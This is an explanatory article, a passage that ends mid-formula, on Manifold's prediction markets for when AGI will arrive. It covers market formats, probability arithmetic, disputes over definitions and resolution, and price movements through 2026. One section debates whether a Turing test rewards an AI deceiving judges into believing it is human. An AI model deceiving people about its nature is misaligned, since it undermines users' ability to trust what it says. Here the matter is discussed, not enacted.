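# Manifold's markets on when AGI will arrive

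## What are these markets, and how does a price become a year?

Manifold is an online prediction market where people bet play money on future events. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. In several of its markets, traders bet on the year artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across intellectual work. No single market is authoritative. The markets have different creators, formats and definitions of AGI, so two of them can show noticeably different years on the same day even when their traders more or less agree.

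Manifold's play money is called mana (Ṁ). Each new user gets Ṁ1,000, and nobody can exchange mana for cash. A share in an outcome pays Ṁ1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price can be read as a probability. When a YES share costs Ṁ0.75, traders as a group put the chance at 75%. A trader who thinks the chance is 85% expects to gain Ṁ0.10 per share, so they buy, which raises the price. Manifold matches their order first with any standing offers from other users, then with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and draws on a pool of mana. The larger the pool, the more mana it takes to move the probability.

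Anyone can open a market on Manifold about anything. The person who opens it normally settles it too, using their own judgement where the wording doesn't decide the outcome, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional cases. That judgement matters much more for a term as disputed as AGI than for a bet on a friend's marathon time.

AGI is awkward to bet on for other reasons too. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (last updated in January 2024) points out that a market cannot reward a correct prediction if the event prevents the payout, and many people think human-level AI might lead to human extinction. A trader who took this seriously would pay less for early AGI than their actual probability, since they could not spend the winnings if AGI caused extinction. It is hard to know whether anyone reasons this way about play money. A more ordinary problem is that mana staked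 on a date in the 2040s can be tied up for two decades, although Manifold softens this with interest-free loans against open positions.

### The markets

None of Manifold's better-known AGI markets has the plain title "When will AGI arrive?". Three come close to asking it.

The biggest is Manifold's *AGI When?*, whose full title adds "High Quality Turing Test". Manifold's own ManifoldAI account created it, and the site uses it for the countdown clock on its AI page. Traders bet on the year when an AI will exist that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges question humans and machines by text and try to tell them apart. The market was open by about autumn 2024, when traders were arguing in its comments about what OpenAI's new o1 model meant for the date. By early 2026 it had about 1,100 traders and a trading volume of Ṁ1.1 million.

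The user RemNi instead made a separate yes-or-no market for each year, from *Will we get AGI before 2024?* up to 2048, all with the same criteria. The series seems to date from 2023, judging by a trader's later defense of its wording on Manifold. Each market has its own traders and pool. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had 316 traders and a volume of Ṁ230,000 in April 2025, while *Will we get AGI before 2028?* had 305 traders and a volume of Ṁ150,000 some months later.

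Daniel Reeves, who trades as dreev, opened the third market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, around March 2025. It had only 40 traders and a volume of Ṁ7,218 in its first weeks, but in November 2025 a moderator made it the baseline for settling RemNi's series.

There are also some much smaller markets on Manifold. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* drew 23 traders and Ṁ12,000. The user Tetraspace copied it from Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of trading. ScroogeMcDuck's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* had six traders. At the start of each year, users vote on whether the previous year had AGI, and the market pays out on the first year for which more than half say yes. SteveSokolowski's market also relies on monthly user polls, but it is about whether six months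 or fewer will separate AGI from superintelligence, so it gives no year for either.

### Exact years and running totals

The house market and the specific-year market split the future into exact years, each with its own price. Only one year can win, and the prices should sum to 100%, so they form a probability distribution.

RemNi's series works as a running total, or cumulative distribution. If AGI arrived in 2027, "before 2028", "before 2029" and every later market would settle YES. A single market can use the same format. Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* has the options "<2025", "<2026", "<2027" and onwards. Based on its creator's personal list of tasks, "<2025" settled NO and every later option settled YES.

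People easily confuse the formats. Soon after Reeves opened his market, a trader asked him whether the years were exact or cumulative. Reeves answered that they were exact and edited the title so that nobody would mistake the market for a cumulative one and bid the last option, "2035+", far too high. The last option should have the highest price in a cumulative market, but in an exact one its price should reflect only the probability left over from the earlier years.

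Converting between the two takes only addition and subtraction. Write F(Y) for the price of "AGI before year Y". Then:

P(AGI in year Y) = F(Y + 1) − F(Y)

To go the other way, add up the exact-year probabilities for every year earlier than Y, and the total is F(Y).

### The yearly series in April 2025

On about 10 April 2025 the 23 open markets in RemNi's series stood at the prices below. The last column applies the subtraction.

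| Market | Price | Year it adds | Implied chance for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2026 | 5% | 2025 | 5% |
| before 2027 | 19% | 2026 | 14% |
| before 2028 | 34% | 2027 | 15% |
| before 2029 | 52% | 2028 | 18% |
| before 2030 | 65% | 2029 | 13% |
| before 2031 | 66% | 2030 | 1% |
| before 2032 | 69% | 2031 | 3% |
| before 2033 | 69% | 2032 | 0% |
| before 2034 | 73% | 2033 | 4% |
| before 2035 | 74% | 2034 | 1% |
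| before 2036 | 76% | 2035 | 2% |
| before 2037 | 78% | 2036 | 2% |
| before 2038 | 79% | 2037 | 1% |
| before 2039 | 78% | 2038 | −1% |
| before 2040 | 80% | 2039 | 2% |
| before 2041 | 81% | 2040 | 1% |
| before 2042 | 82% | 2041 | 1% |
| before 2043 | 83% | 2042 | 1% |
| before 2044 | 84% | 2043 | 1% |
| before 2045 | 87% | 2044 | 3% |
| before 2046 | 88% | 2045 | 1% |
| before 2047 | 89% | 2046 | 1% |
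| before 2048 | 90% | 2047 | 1% |
| no market | – | 2048 or later, or never | 10% |

The easiest date to take from this is the median, the point at which the running total reaches 50%. The total was 34% for the end of 2027 and 52% for the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2028. If the 18-point rise is spread evenly over the year, the total reaches 50% after 16 of those points, in late 2028.

The expected year is the sum of each year multiplied by its implied chance. The final 10% has no year attached, so the result depends on where it is placed. Placing all of it at 2048, the earliest possible year, gives an expected year of about 2032, more than three years after the median. Placing it at 2060 gives about 2033, and placing it at 2100 gives about 2037. The median is late 2028 in every case, because it depends only on how much probability lies beyond it, not on how far beyond.

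Some of the numbers in the last column are clearly not anyone's forecast. Presumably no trader thought AGI was thirteen times as likely to arrive in 2029 as in 2030. The entry for 2038 is negative because "before 2039" stood at 78% and "before 2038" at 79%. Those probabilities are inconsistent, since any AGI that arrives before 2038 also arrives before 2039.

In principle, a trader could profit from such a gap without risk by buying YES on "before 2039" for Ṁ78 and NO on "before 2038" for Ṁ21. The pair costs Ṁ99 and pays at least Ṁ100 whatever happens, and Ṁ200 if AGI arrives during 2038. But the sure profit is about 1%, the wait could be close to thirteen years, and the purchase would move both prices, so it is not surprising that nobody had closed the gap.

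The software doesn't prevent these reversals, because each market in the series is priced separately. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?*, a trader suggested to RemNi that one multiple-choice market with unlinked answers would suit these dates. That would be tidier, but unlinked answers can contradict each other too. Another user opened a market on when Manifold would add a proper format for dates and sketched how it might work. Suppose "before 2026", "before 2027" and "before 2028" stand at 20%, 25% and 30%, and someone places a bet that would raise the middle one to 35%. Under that design, the site would put part of the bet on the later date, leaving the three at 20%, 32% and 32%, still in order.

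Exact-year markets avoid this problem. No year can have a negative price, so when the prices sum to 100%, the running total can never fall. Prices can still vary oddly between neighboring years without contradicting each other. In an early comment on the house market, a trader complained that 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044.

### Why the house market showed 2031

In the spring of 2025, a trader called Underscore noticed that the house market's headline read "2031 expected", even though its buckets for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which seemed to put the median in 2029 or earlier.

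The trader Bayesian explained on Manifold that the headline year is a weighted sum, not a median. It is roughly 0.1% times 2024, plus 2% times 2025, and so on up to 3% times 2049. If the 62% probability on the early years averaged about 2027.5, the other 38% had to average only about 2037 for the overall figure to be 2031. The yearly series had a similar distribution that April, with 65% before 2030 and an expected year of 2032.

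So "2031 expected" meant that traders thought AGI considerably more likely to arrive before 2031 than after it. The distribution is cut off on the left, because AGI cannot arrive in the past, but has a long tail on the right, which makes the mean later than the median. The headline is easy to misread partly because it shows the mean, while the market's description gives the purpose as finding "the Manifold community's median prediction".

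### The last bucket

The last bucket in the house market is for 2049, which Manifold labelled "2049-2050" in April 2025. The market's description doesn't cover what happens if AGI comes later than that or never. When a trader raised this around March 2025, Reeves, who had been betting heavily on "after 2025", replied that he was now nervous about losing everything if the answer was 2051. Others answered that such a bucket is usually read as "2049+". In a later exchange, traders assumed that the market would settle on 2049 if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2048, and the shape of the price graph suggested that people were already trading it that way.

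A share in 2049 is therefore a bet that AGI will arrive in 2049, later, or never, but the weighted sum counts all of that probability as 2049.

The last bucket, 2049, strongly affects the expected year that Manifold displays. Each five percentage points that traders move from 2029 to 2049 make the expected year exactly one year later. When 62% of the probability was in 2029 or earlier, such a move left the median in that range. Manifold at one point later displayed an expected year of 2046. Because nothing is counted beyond the last bucket, a mean that late requires well over half of the probability to be in the 2040s.

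The cap also works in the opposite direction, making the headline earlier than the true mean of traders' beliefs, because the sum counts an arrival in 2075 as 2049. Strictly speaking, if traders give any chance to AGI never arriving, the true mean doesn't exist, since no year can stand for "never". The displayed figure then depends on the final year the market's maker chose. Tetraspace's copy of the Metaculus question runs to 2100, so 3% at its far end would add about two years to an expected date around 2030. The same 3% in the house market's last bucket would add little more than half a year.

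News coverage doesn't always distinguish the mean from the median. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Manifold's traders thought it "a coin flip" whether AGI would arise before or after 2036, which would make 2036 the median. But if the figure came from the house market's headline, it was a mean, and the median may have been several years earlier or later.

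## What would count as AGI, and who decides?

The three main markets define AGI differently. The house market is about an AI that could pass a hard Turing test. RemNi's yearly series is about an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and Reeves's specific-year market is about an AI that employers would choose over a human remote worker. A system could meet the first definition years before the last, or the other way round. All three definitions leave a good deal to the judgment of whoever settles the market.

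### The definitions

The house market resolves to the year in which an AI becomes "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to identify the AI, and the human participants do their best to show that they are human.

The description on Manifold refers traders to two outside test protocols instead of setting its own. One is a question that Matthew Barnett wrote for Metaculus, apparently *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The other is a wager on Long Bets, a site for public long-term bets, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029 and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicts that none will. A computer passes if the judges cannot "reliably" identify it, and one trader wondered what percentage "reliably" would mean. The house market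 accepts any test of similar quality, and its description ends by noting that the criteria are "still in draft form".

RemNi described AGI as a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", which includes the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", but gave no test for it. A market in the series settles YES if someone creates such a system and publicly announces it before the year in the title. In an early comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi explained that no existing list of criteria seemed quite right. RemNi planned to stay close to the general consensus on the term and to write a list if no good one turned up, but no list was ever added to the description.

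Reeves took his definition from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted "drop-in remote workers". Khoja quotes the passage in *AI and Its Consequences*. The AI joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack and can work alone for the equivalent of weeks to finish a big project. It doesn't have to be able to do physical work.

In his FAQ on Manifold, Reeves says an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count. One that is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, counts if it would "commonly make sense" to use it instead of hiring someone, though he had not decided how commonly. The AI needn't be available to the public, but he won't simply believe "Sam Altman or whoever" and will err on the side of disbelief.

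Passing a long Turing test isn't necessarily enough for Reeves, because an AI might stay coherent for a few hours and still be unable to plan over weeks or months. He could still count an AI as AGI if it failed the test for a silly reason, such as refusing to lie. If all the ingredients of AGI exist but nobody has combined them in a system that meets the criteria, he is inclined to wait until somebody does.

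It is harder to decide how good the AI has to be. In early April 2025 Reeves suggested that it should be good enough that anyone hiring a remote worker should prefer it, leaving aside legal, ethical and PR reasons. A person would still be the better choice only if they were a rare, very expensive superstar or a barely literate worker who costs very little. At almost every price in between, the AI would do better work.

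A week later Reeves recommended a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI against skilled adults, and wrote that the only step left was to choose "competent, expert, or virtuoso" as the threshold. In the paper these mean performing at least as well as 50%, 90% or 99% of skilled adults, so the choice could easily move the date by years. He had not chosen one, but an automatic summary at the foot of the market's page listed the DeepMind criteria as the definition. Reeves had already warned readers not to believe "what magically appears down here". He had also put a warning in capitals at the top, telling people not to trade until the definition was ready, but they traded anyway.

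### Is a Turing test the right test?

Traders complain most often that a Turing test rewards deception. A trader called Primer told Reeves that an aligned AI, one that reliably does what people want, would not fool its users into thinking it was human, so a market that required a pass would really be about when *unaligned* AGI arrives. A trader on Manifold argued more practically that the first AGIs will probably come from big labs that try to stop their models deceiving people, so a market based on deception would settle a year or two late.

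Reeves replied that an AI isn't unaligned just because it is willing to play a human in a test. If people dislike that, the organizers can reverse the role-play and have the human participants pretend to be AI versions of themselves, so that everyone gives the same answer to "are you human?" They could also copyedit the humans' messages and insert delays, so that judges can't go by typos or typing speed. He wants a test in which judges can identify the AI only by some human ability it lacks. Primer thought this was a long way from a simple Turing test, and that there was "no way such a test will actually be performed".

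That second objection is hard to answer. Strictly, the house market doesn't require a test, since the AI only has to be *capable* of passing one. But without a test, someone has to decide how the AI would have done. One trader asked when the tests were due, and how anyone could know that current AI wouldn't already pass. Primer knew of no plans for any, and thought the best hope of settling such markets was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede their bet. Another trader believed that Long Bets was committed to a test in 2029, but expected that nobody would train an AI to lie well enough to pass, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's exact terms. Traders in the house market would learn very little from that result about whether AGI had arrived.

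Judges also learn, and several commenters on Manifold argue that the more judges know about the weak points of near-AGI systems, the more often they will catch a real AGI. A test written in 2025 would be full of trick questions that would be useless two years later, and many of the human participants would fail them too. The last point, if anything, weakens the objection, because a question that both people and machines fail doesn't help a judge tell them apart.

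The rest of the objection is stronger, since an expert judge needs only one reliable giveaway to identify an AI. A trader called Haiku argued that even an AI able to rule the world would have such a giveaway, if people could confine it and study it properly.

Traders worry less that a lesser system will pass the test than that a real AGI will fail it, which is the concern behind all of these arguments. Reeves thinks it "pretty unlikely" that anything short of AGI would survive hours of questioning by AI experts who are comparing it with science PhDs. Another trader added that the test is deliberately biased against machines so that a pass would leave no doubt. If they are right, the house market's date for AGI is more likely to be too late than too early.

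An experiment soon tested these views. In spring 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a study in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI, then picked the one they thought was human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had prompted to act human, 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

One trader on Manifold took this as strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or would do so very soon. Others said it didn't count, because the chats lasted five minutes instead of two hours or more and the judges were not AI experts. A trader who had tried the experiment online was unimpressed by the other participants, because a judge who can't tell the difference can choose at random and hold the AI to 50%. That is a little harsh, as people rarely know when an AI has fooled them. Still, the study is better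 evidence about casual conversation than about the test in the house market.

### How the yearly series got a new rule

By mid-March 2025 RemNi had deleted their account, leaving about two dozen markets with a three-sentence definition and nobody to interpret it. Reeves, who is also a Manifold moderator, first asked traders whether the series could follow one of two Metaculus questions. He then proposed that it follow the house market, which many users already knew from the countdown clock.

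Some traders on Manifold liked the idea, but others had bet on NO because they expected that no Turing test would be enough. A trader called MalachiteEagle considered "learn quickly, and learn from experience" central to the question and thought no deployed model did anything like it. Primer pointed out that the phrase could mean that an AI must constantly retrain itself, or that extensive note-taking might be enough, like the notes Claude was then keeping while it played Pokémon.

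Another proposal was to cancel the series, which on Manifold means undoing everyone's trades, and start again with clearer criteria. A trader objected that the site gets worse if people can lose their profits years later. Primer leaned towards cancelling, and wanted moderators with no stake in the outcome to take part and traders in all the sister markets to have a say.

Like the series, Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* lost its creator. In the comments, a trader asked how to reach whoever settles the markets of deleted accounts. The worry was that a stranger would read "hint at" literally and settle YES on a corporate maneuver.

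Later in 2025 Reeves set out the options again on Manifold and offered his own market as an honest attempt at the best definition. A trader named Dulaman called this an attempt to "co-opt" the series for a much weaker definition. Dulaman argued that an AI could replace a programmer on one code repository without being able to learn from experience. Another trader, DavidHiggs, replied that an AI able to do most remote jobs would very likely need to keep learning.

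On 2 November 2025 the moderator Stralor added a rule to the series. Manifold's current wording makes Reeves's specific-year market the "baseline" for the yearly markets. If Reeves's market settles NO for every year a yearly market covers, the yearly market settles NO too. If it settles YES for one of those years, that only opens a review, in which "we dig into the nitty gritty".

This puts a ceiling on the series. Write B(Y) for the chance that the specific-year market settles on a year before Y, and u for the chance that the review then upholds the YES. The chance that "before Y" settles YES is:

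F(Y) = B(Y) × u

Since u cannot exceed 1, F(Y) cannot exceed B(Y). If B(2028) were 20% and traders expected the review to uphold a YES three times in four, "before 2028" should trade at 15%. If the series price were higher than the baseline's, traders could profit by buying NO in the series and YES on the matching years in Reeves's market.

The review resolves Dulaman's objection, because a baseline that is too easy cannot force a YES, but it doesn't help if the baseline is too strict. RemNi set no condition on cost or speed, so an AI that could do everything a person can, but slowly and expensively, might meet RemNi's description but not Reeves's. The series would then settle NO.

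It is also odd to make so much depend on such a small market. At some point after the edit, *Will we get AGI before 2028?* had 271 traders and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* had 222. The market that now governs both had 40 in its first weeks, when Reeves was still asking for help with the definition.

### Should Reeves be betting?

Reeves bets in his own market and in the yearly series. He told traders in the series that he was betting heavily on NO for the next few years and that they should allow for his bias. A strict definition of AGI makes those bets more likely to win. But his first choice for the series was the house market's Turing test, which he expected to be easier to satisfy than the remote-worker test, and so worse for his bets.

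Several traders on Manifold still thought Reeves shouldn't trade. One sold their shares, saying that nobody should bet on markets that involve judgement calls. Primer expected many people to stay away from a market whose creator traded while changing the criteria. Primer suggested that Reeves run a provisional market until he had fixed the definition, then cancel it and open a real one, perhaps with someone else in charge.

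Reeves answered that he makes markets mostly to bet in them. He wouldn't mind if the blogger Scott Alexander bet in his own markets, because Alexander wouldn't cheat and would probably lean against his own position out of worry about the conflict of interest. Reeves thinks markets are so hard to define and settle that trust in the creator matters most, whether or not the creator trades. He would sooner trust someone who trades but promises to explain their reasoning than someone who stays out and writes vague criteria. He promised to hear objections and to outsource the final decision "if needed", but admitted that traders had to trust him on what "if needed" meant. He said people could simply wait until they were satisfied with the changing criteria.

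This is a reasonable defense of the market as he opened it, but it works less well after November 2025. Traders in the yearly series hadn't chosen Reeves as their judge, and many already held positions when Stralor tied those positions to Reeves's market, so they could not simply wait.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that Brockman, asked if this was a formal declaration, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

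Huang didn't define AGI in September, though in March he had defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds no particular definition or test in either man's statement. Both men also had a commercial interest, since Brockman was selling the model and Huang was selling the chips that OpenAI trained it on.

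None of the three main markets resolves on the basis of an executive's statement. The house market depends on whether Astra could pass a long test with expert judges. AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. But the house market resolves to the year in which a capable system exists, so if a later test showed that Astra could pass, traders would have a good case for 2026.

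Under Reeves's wording the claim looks weak, even though Brockman linked the "AGI era" to something close to remote work. He told reporters that Astra could "zip through spreadsheets, fill out forms, and navigate across web pages" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). On benchmarks of computer work, OpenAI reported scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't translate directly into hiring decisions, but they hardly suggest a worker that nearly every employer would prefer to a person. The consultancy Forrester accepted the claim in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but on its own scale, which is not DeepMind's, "competent" means an AI that works within a specific domain under close supervision, and such an AI would hardly be a drop-in worker.

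In the yearly series, the main doubt about Astra is whether it learns from experience. OpenAI had announced Astra publicly, and by one measure it learned quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But Forrester notes that what Astra learns "dies with the run", much the same gap that MalachiteEagle described in March 2025. RemNi's rule of thumb is to follow the general consensus, but there wasn't one. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, said it was not claiming AGI, and the AI critic Gary Marcus attacked Huang for offering no evidence. The review that would weigh all this starts only if Reeves's market first settles on 2026.

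Manifold's moderators do not seem to have ruled on Astra. That February, a trader had shared a similar claim in Manifold's comments, posting a *Nature* article that argued AI already had human-level intelligence. An account run by three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in the same comments, writing "We are not AGI" and citing the lack of persistent learning.

Two small Manifold markets come closer to the kind of claim that Brockman and Huang made. *Will AI be officially recognized as ‘AGI’* requires an official announcement by a major lab and a general consensus among independent experts. Brockman's remarks were arguably not an official announcement, and there was plainly no such consensus. ScroogeMcDuck's poll market is decided by a vote alone. The vote on 2026 is due at the start of 2027, but it depends on someone remembering to hold it. A trader had to remind ScroogeMcDuck, who was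 on hiatus, about the poll for 2024.

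## How have the dates moved, and why?

The latest available prices are from spring 2026, so they don't reflect traders' reactions to Brockman's and Huang's claims that September. Manifold's price for "before 2027" was 3% on or shortly before 9 May, almost four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The biggest move on record came in 2025, towards later dates. In February, traders put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 47%. By the end of October it had fallen to 15%, and it was still 15% the following spring.

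### The readings

Most of the figures below come from saved copies of the market pages. A copy's contents can be older than its save date, so the dates given here are also based on its newest comments and trading volume. The February 2025 figures come from *Forecasting AGI*, an Alignment Forum post that listed the prices in RemNi's yearly series.

| Date | before 2027 | before 2028 | before 2029 | Median |
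|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | 47% | 57% | spring 2028 |
| 3 April 2025 | – | 25% | 50% | end of 2028 |
| 9–10 April 2025 | 17–19% | 34% | 52% | late 2028 |
| May 2025 | 18% | – | – | – |
| 29–30 October 2025 | – | 15% | 26% | after 2028 |
| November 2025 | – | 14% | 25% | after 2028 |
| February 2026 | 5% | – | – | – |
| April–May 2026 | 3% | 15% | 29% | after 2028 |

From October 2025 these prices put the median after 2028, but they don't show how long after. Estimating that would require prices for the 2030s, and the last full set of those is from April 2025.

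The house market's headline is an expected year, not a median.

| Date | Expected year | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2029 or earlier |
| May 2025 | 2034 | – |
| March 2026 | 2036 and 2038 | – |

The two figures for March 2026 come from copies stored on the same day. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 would account for the two-year difference, so either someone traded between the copies or one of them was older than it looked. The Information reported a "coin flip" on 2036 in an article that seems to date from about December 2025. If that was this market's headline, it fits the trend.

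Two other headline years are easy to misdate. A copy stored in December 2025 shows 2032, but its comments are from 2024 and its trading volume is only Ṁ650,000, so the figure is probably about a year older than the copy. A copy stored in May 2026 shows 2046, but it lacks the comments traders posted in February, so that figure may also be older than its copy.

Reeves's specific-year market has no usable price history. An early copy on Manifold shows "2035" beside the title, but the year appears to be the market's closing date rather than a forecast.

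### How much was just the passage of time?

A "before 2028" market should lose value even if nobody changes their mind, because every month without AGI is one fewer month in which it could arrive in time. Write F(Y) for the old price of "before Y", and e for the chance, on the same old prices, that AGI would have arrived by now. If it hasn't arrived, the new price should be:

(F(Y) − e) / (1 − e)

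In April 2025 the series gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025 and a 14% chance of arriving in 2026. Spreading the 14 points evenly over 2026 gives a total chance of about 10% that AGI would arrive by early May 2026.

| Market | April 2025 | Expected in spring 2026 from time alone | Actual price in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2027 | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| before 2028 | 34% | 27% | 15% |
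| before 2029 | 52% | 47% | 29% |

The passage of time alone explains more than half of the fall in "before 2027", but only 7 of the 19 points that "before 2028" lost and 5 of the 23 that "before 2029" lost. Most of the move to later dates needs some other explanation.

### Why did the dates move later in 2025?

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a trader on Manifold asked why the probability of AGI "before 2027" had dropped. Another user, Dulaman, answered that hype was very high after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, then died down as people started using newer models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Dulaman added that very few people had tried these models at their most powerful settings, so most consumers saw less dramatic progress than tech leaders described.

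Dulaman then noticed that the graph had already fallen before OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, which was a problem for this account. Another trader suggested that people had realized RemNi was gone, and that moderators would be "predictably more conservative" when they settled the market.

The dated prices support Dulaman's doubt. "Before 2028" fell from 47% in February to 25% on 3 April, and had recovered only to 34% by 9 April. Disappointment with GPT-5 can't explain a fall four months before its release, and neither can disappointment with the released version of o3.

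Excitement can fade without bad news, though, and there is some direct evidence that o3 had excited traders. Around the start of 2025, a trader who had bought Ṁ307 of YES on "before 2028" wrote on Manifold that "maybe o3 is what ilya saw a year ago". This referred to an old rumor that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had seen something close to AGI inside the company. If purchases like this pushed the price up over the winter, it could have drifted back down once they stopped.

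The timing also fits the explanation about moderators, since traders were discussing RemNi's deleted account by mid-March. At least one of them, CamillePerrin, was betting on strict settlement, and wrote on Manifold that without clear criteria the market would presumably settle YES only once AGI was obvious to the "man-in-the-street". But Reeves thought many traders had expected RemNi to be strict too, so it is less clear that the moderators' arrival should have lowered prices much. Reeves was also betting on NO himself by then, and in markets this small one determined trader could have caused part of the fall.

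Prices barely moved when the rule did change. Stralor tied the series to Reeves's market on 2 November, and "Before 2028" on Manifold went from 15% on 29 October to 14% on 4 November. "Before 2029" went from 26% on 30 October to 25% on 23 November. Traders may have allowed for a strict rule months earlier, but then its effect is mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened in the spring.

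The house market's creator had not left, but its expected year also moved later, from 2031 in April to 2034 in May and at least 2036 by the following March. Worries about who would settle RemNi's markets can't explain that change, so they account for at most part of the overall move to later dates.

A few large bets on the distant future could have caused the house market's jump between April and May, since moving 15 percentage points from 2029 to 2049 would add three years to the expected year. The timing is also consistent with disappointment in o3, which OpenAI released around then. But if o3 had changed many minds about AGI, the near dates should have moved too, and "before 2027" on Manifold was still at 18% in May, about where it had been in early April.

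GPT-5's effect is harder to judge. "Before 2028" fell by more than half between April and late October, but there are no readings in between to show whether it fell before or after GPT-5's release in August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, offers some support for an effect from outside the markets. He had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, which might have meant that by August models could complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a person eight hours. He saw progress only "somewhat faster" than the historical rate and no very large jumps, despite much bigger training runs.

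This was hardly a slowdown compared with earlier years. Greenblatt noted that the length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But a trader who had bought "before 2028" at 47% in February presumably expected even faster progress, and would have had good reason to sell. In late October, DavidHiggs wrote on Manifold that AI-informed circles had perhaps given AGI better than even odds of arriving by the end of the decade "for a few months, but certainly not anymore".

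Fading excitement is therefore the best-supported of the three explanations, since it fits the drop in spring and could have affected both markets. GPT-5 may well have prolonged it, but so far the only evidence for this is a trader's suggestion.

### Did the advances of 2026 move the prices?

Opinion among AI forecasters shifted again over the winter. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were rocking his profession. The mood had changed by the time the podcast host Rob Wiblin published a video he had recorded on why many experts' timelines had lengthened.

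Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their reasons included the results of newly evaluated models and a revised estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster.

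Manifold's traders moved in the same direction, but much less. "Before 2029" rose from 25% in November to 29% by mid-April, and "before 2028" rose from 14% to 15% by early May. Each price should have fallen two or three points as its deadline got closer, so the underlying rise was about four to six points. A few trades could explain a rise that small. Traders could also accept the new evidence about coding without changing their view of AGI much, because an AI can replace software engineers and still fall short of RemNi's definition.

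The price of "Before 2027" kept falling, from 5% in February to 3% by May. Prices this low are probably a little too high, because betting against them earns so little. In May, someone certain of NO would have paid Ṁ0.97 for a share that paid Ṁ1 after the end of the year, a profit of about 3% for a wait of nearly eight months. Many traders could earn more by using their mana elsewhere.

### What else can move a price?

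Very small bets can move these markets. In one trade recorded on Manifold, a Ṁ100 bet on NO, a tenth of what every new user gets for free, lowered the probability of "before 2027" from 35% to 30%.

A comparison from April 2025 suggests that some of the moves had little to do with news about AI. Besides the yearly series, RemNi ran eight markets on whether AGI would come before some other event, such as a person walking on Mars or the manufacture of a million humanoid robots. Each of the eight had the same price on 3 April as on 9 April, while "before 2028" rose by nine points. Important news about AI would probably have moved at least one of the eight, unless nobody was trading them.

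Thin trading also explains some of the strange shape of the April distribution. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* was at 61% on 9 April and 65% about a day later, while the markets for every later year in the series stayed the same. This rise made 2030 look so much less likely than 2029. At 61%, the chances of AGI arriving were 9% for 2029 and 5% for 2030, which is a plausible forecast.

The house market's odd price for 2043 came from an early jump to 13%. If the rest of the distribution averaged around 2031, the extra nine or so points would have pushed the expected year about a year later. The smallest markets are hardly forecasts. In April 2026, ScroogeMcDuck's poll market, *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, had a volume of Ṁ533, and every year from 2026 to 2035 was priced between 6% and 10%.

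Normally other traders would correct a wrong price, but for distant dates they have little reason to. For example, a trader in April 2025 might think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2048 and, if it does, will probably arrive in about five years. If they could earn 5% a year on other bets, a YES share, which pays as soon as AGI arrives, would be worth 0.80 / 1.05⁵, or about Ṁ0.63. A NO share pays only at the end of 2047, so it would be worth 0.20 / 1.05²³, or less than Ṁ0.07. This trader would buy YES below 63% and NO above about 93%, and wouldn't trade at prices in between. Manifold's interest-free loans narrow that range, but only very generous loans would close it.

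At least one trader did worry that mana would be worthless after AGI. SahilDeshmukh wrote on Manifold that the only reasonable bet was NO, since by then "we're all done for anyways, so no point having mana". Let p be a trader's chance of AGI before the deadline and d the chance that AGI, if it comes, makes mana worthless. A YES share is then worth p(1 − d) and a NO share 1 − p, so the trader is indifferent between them when the price of YES is:

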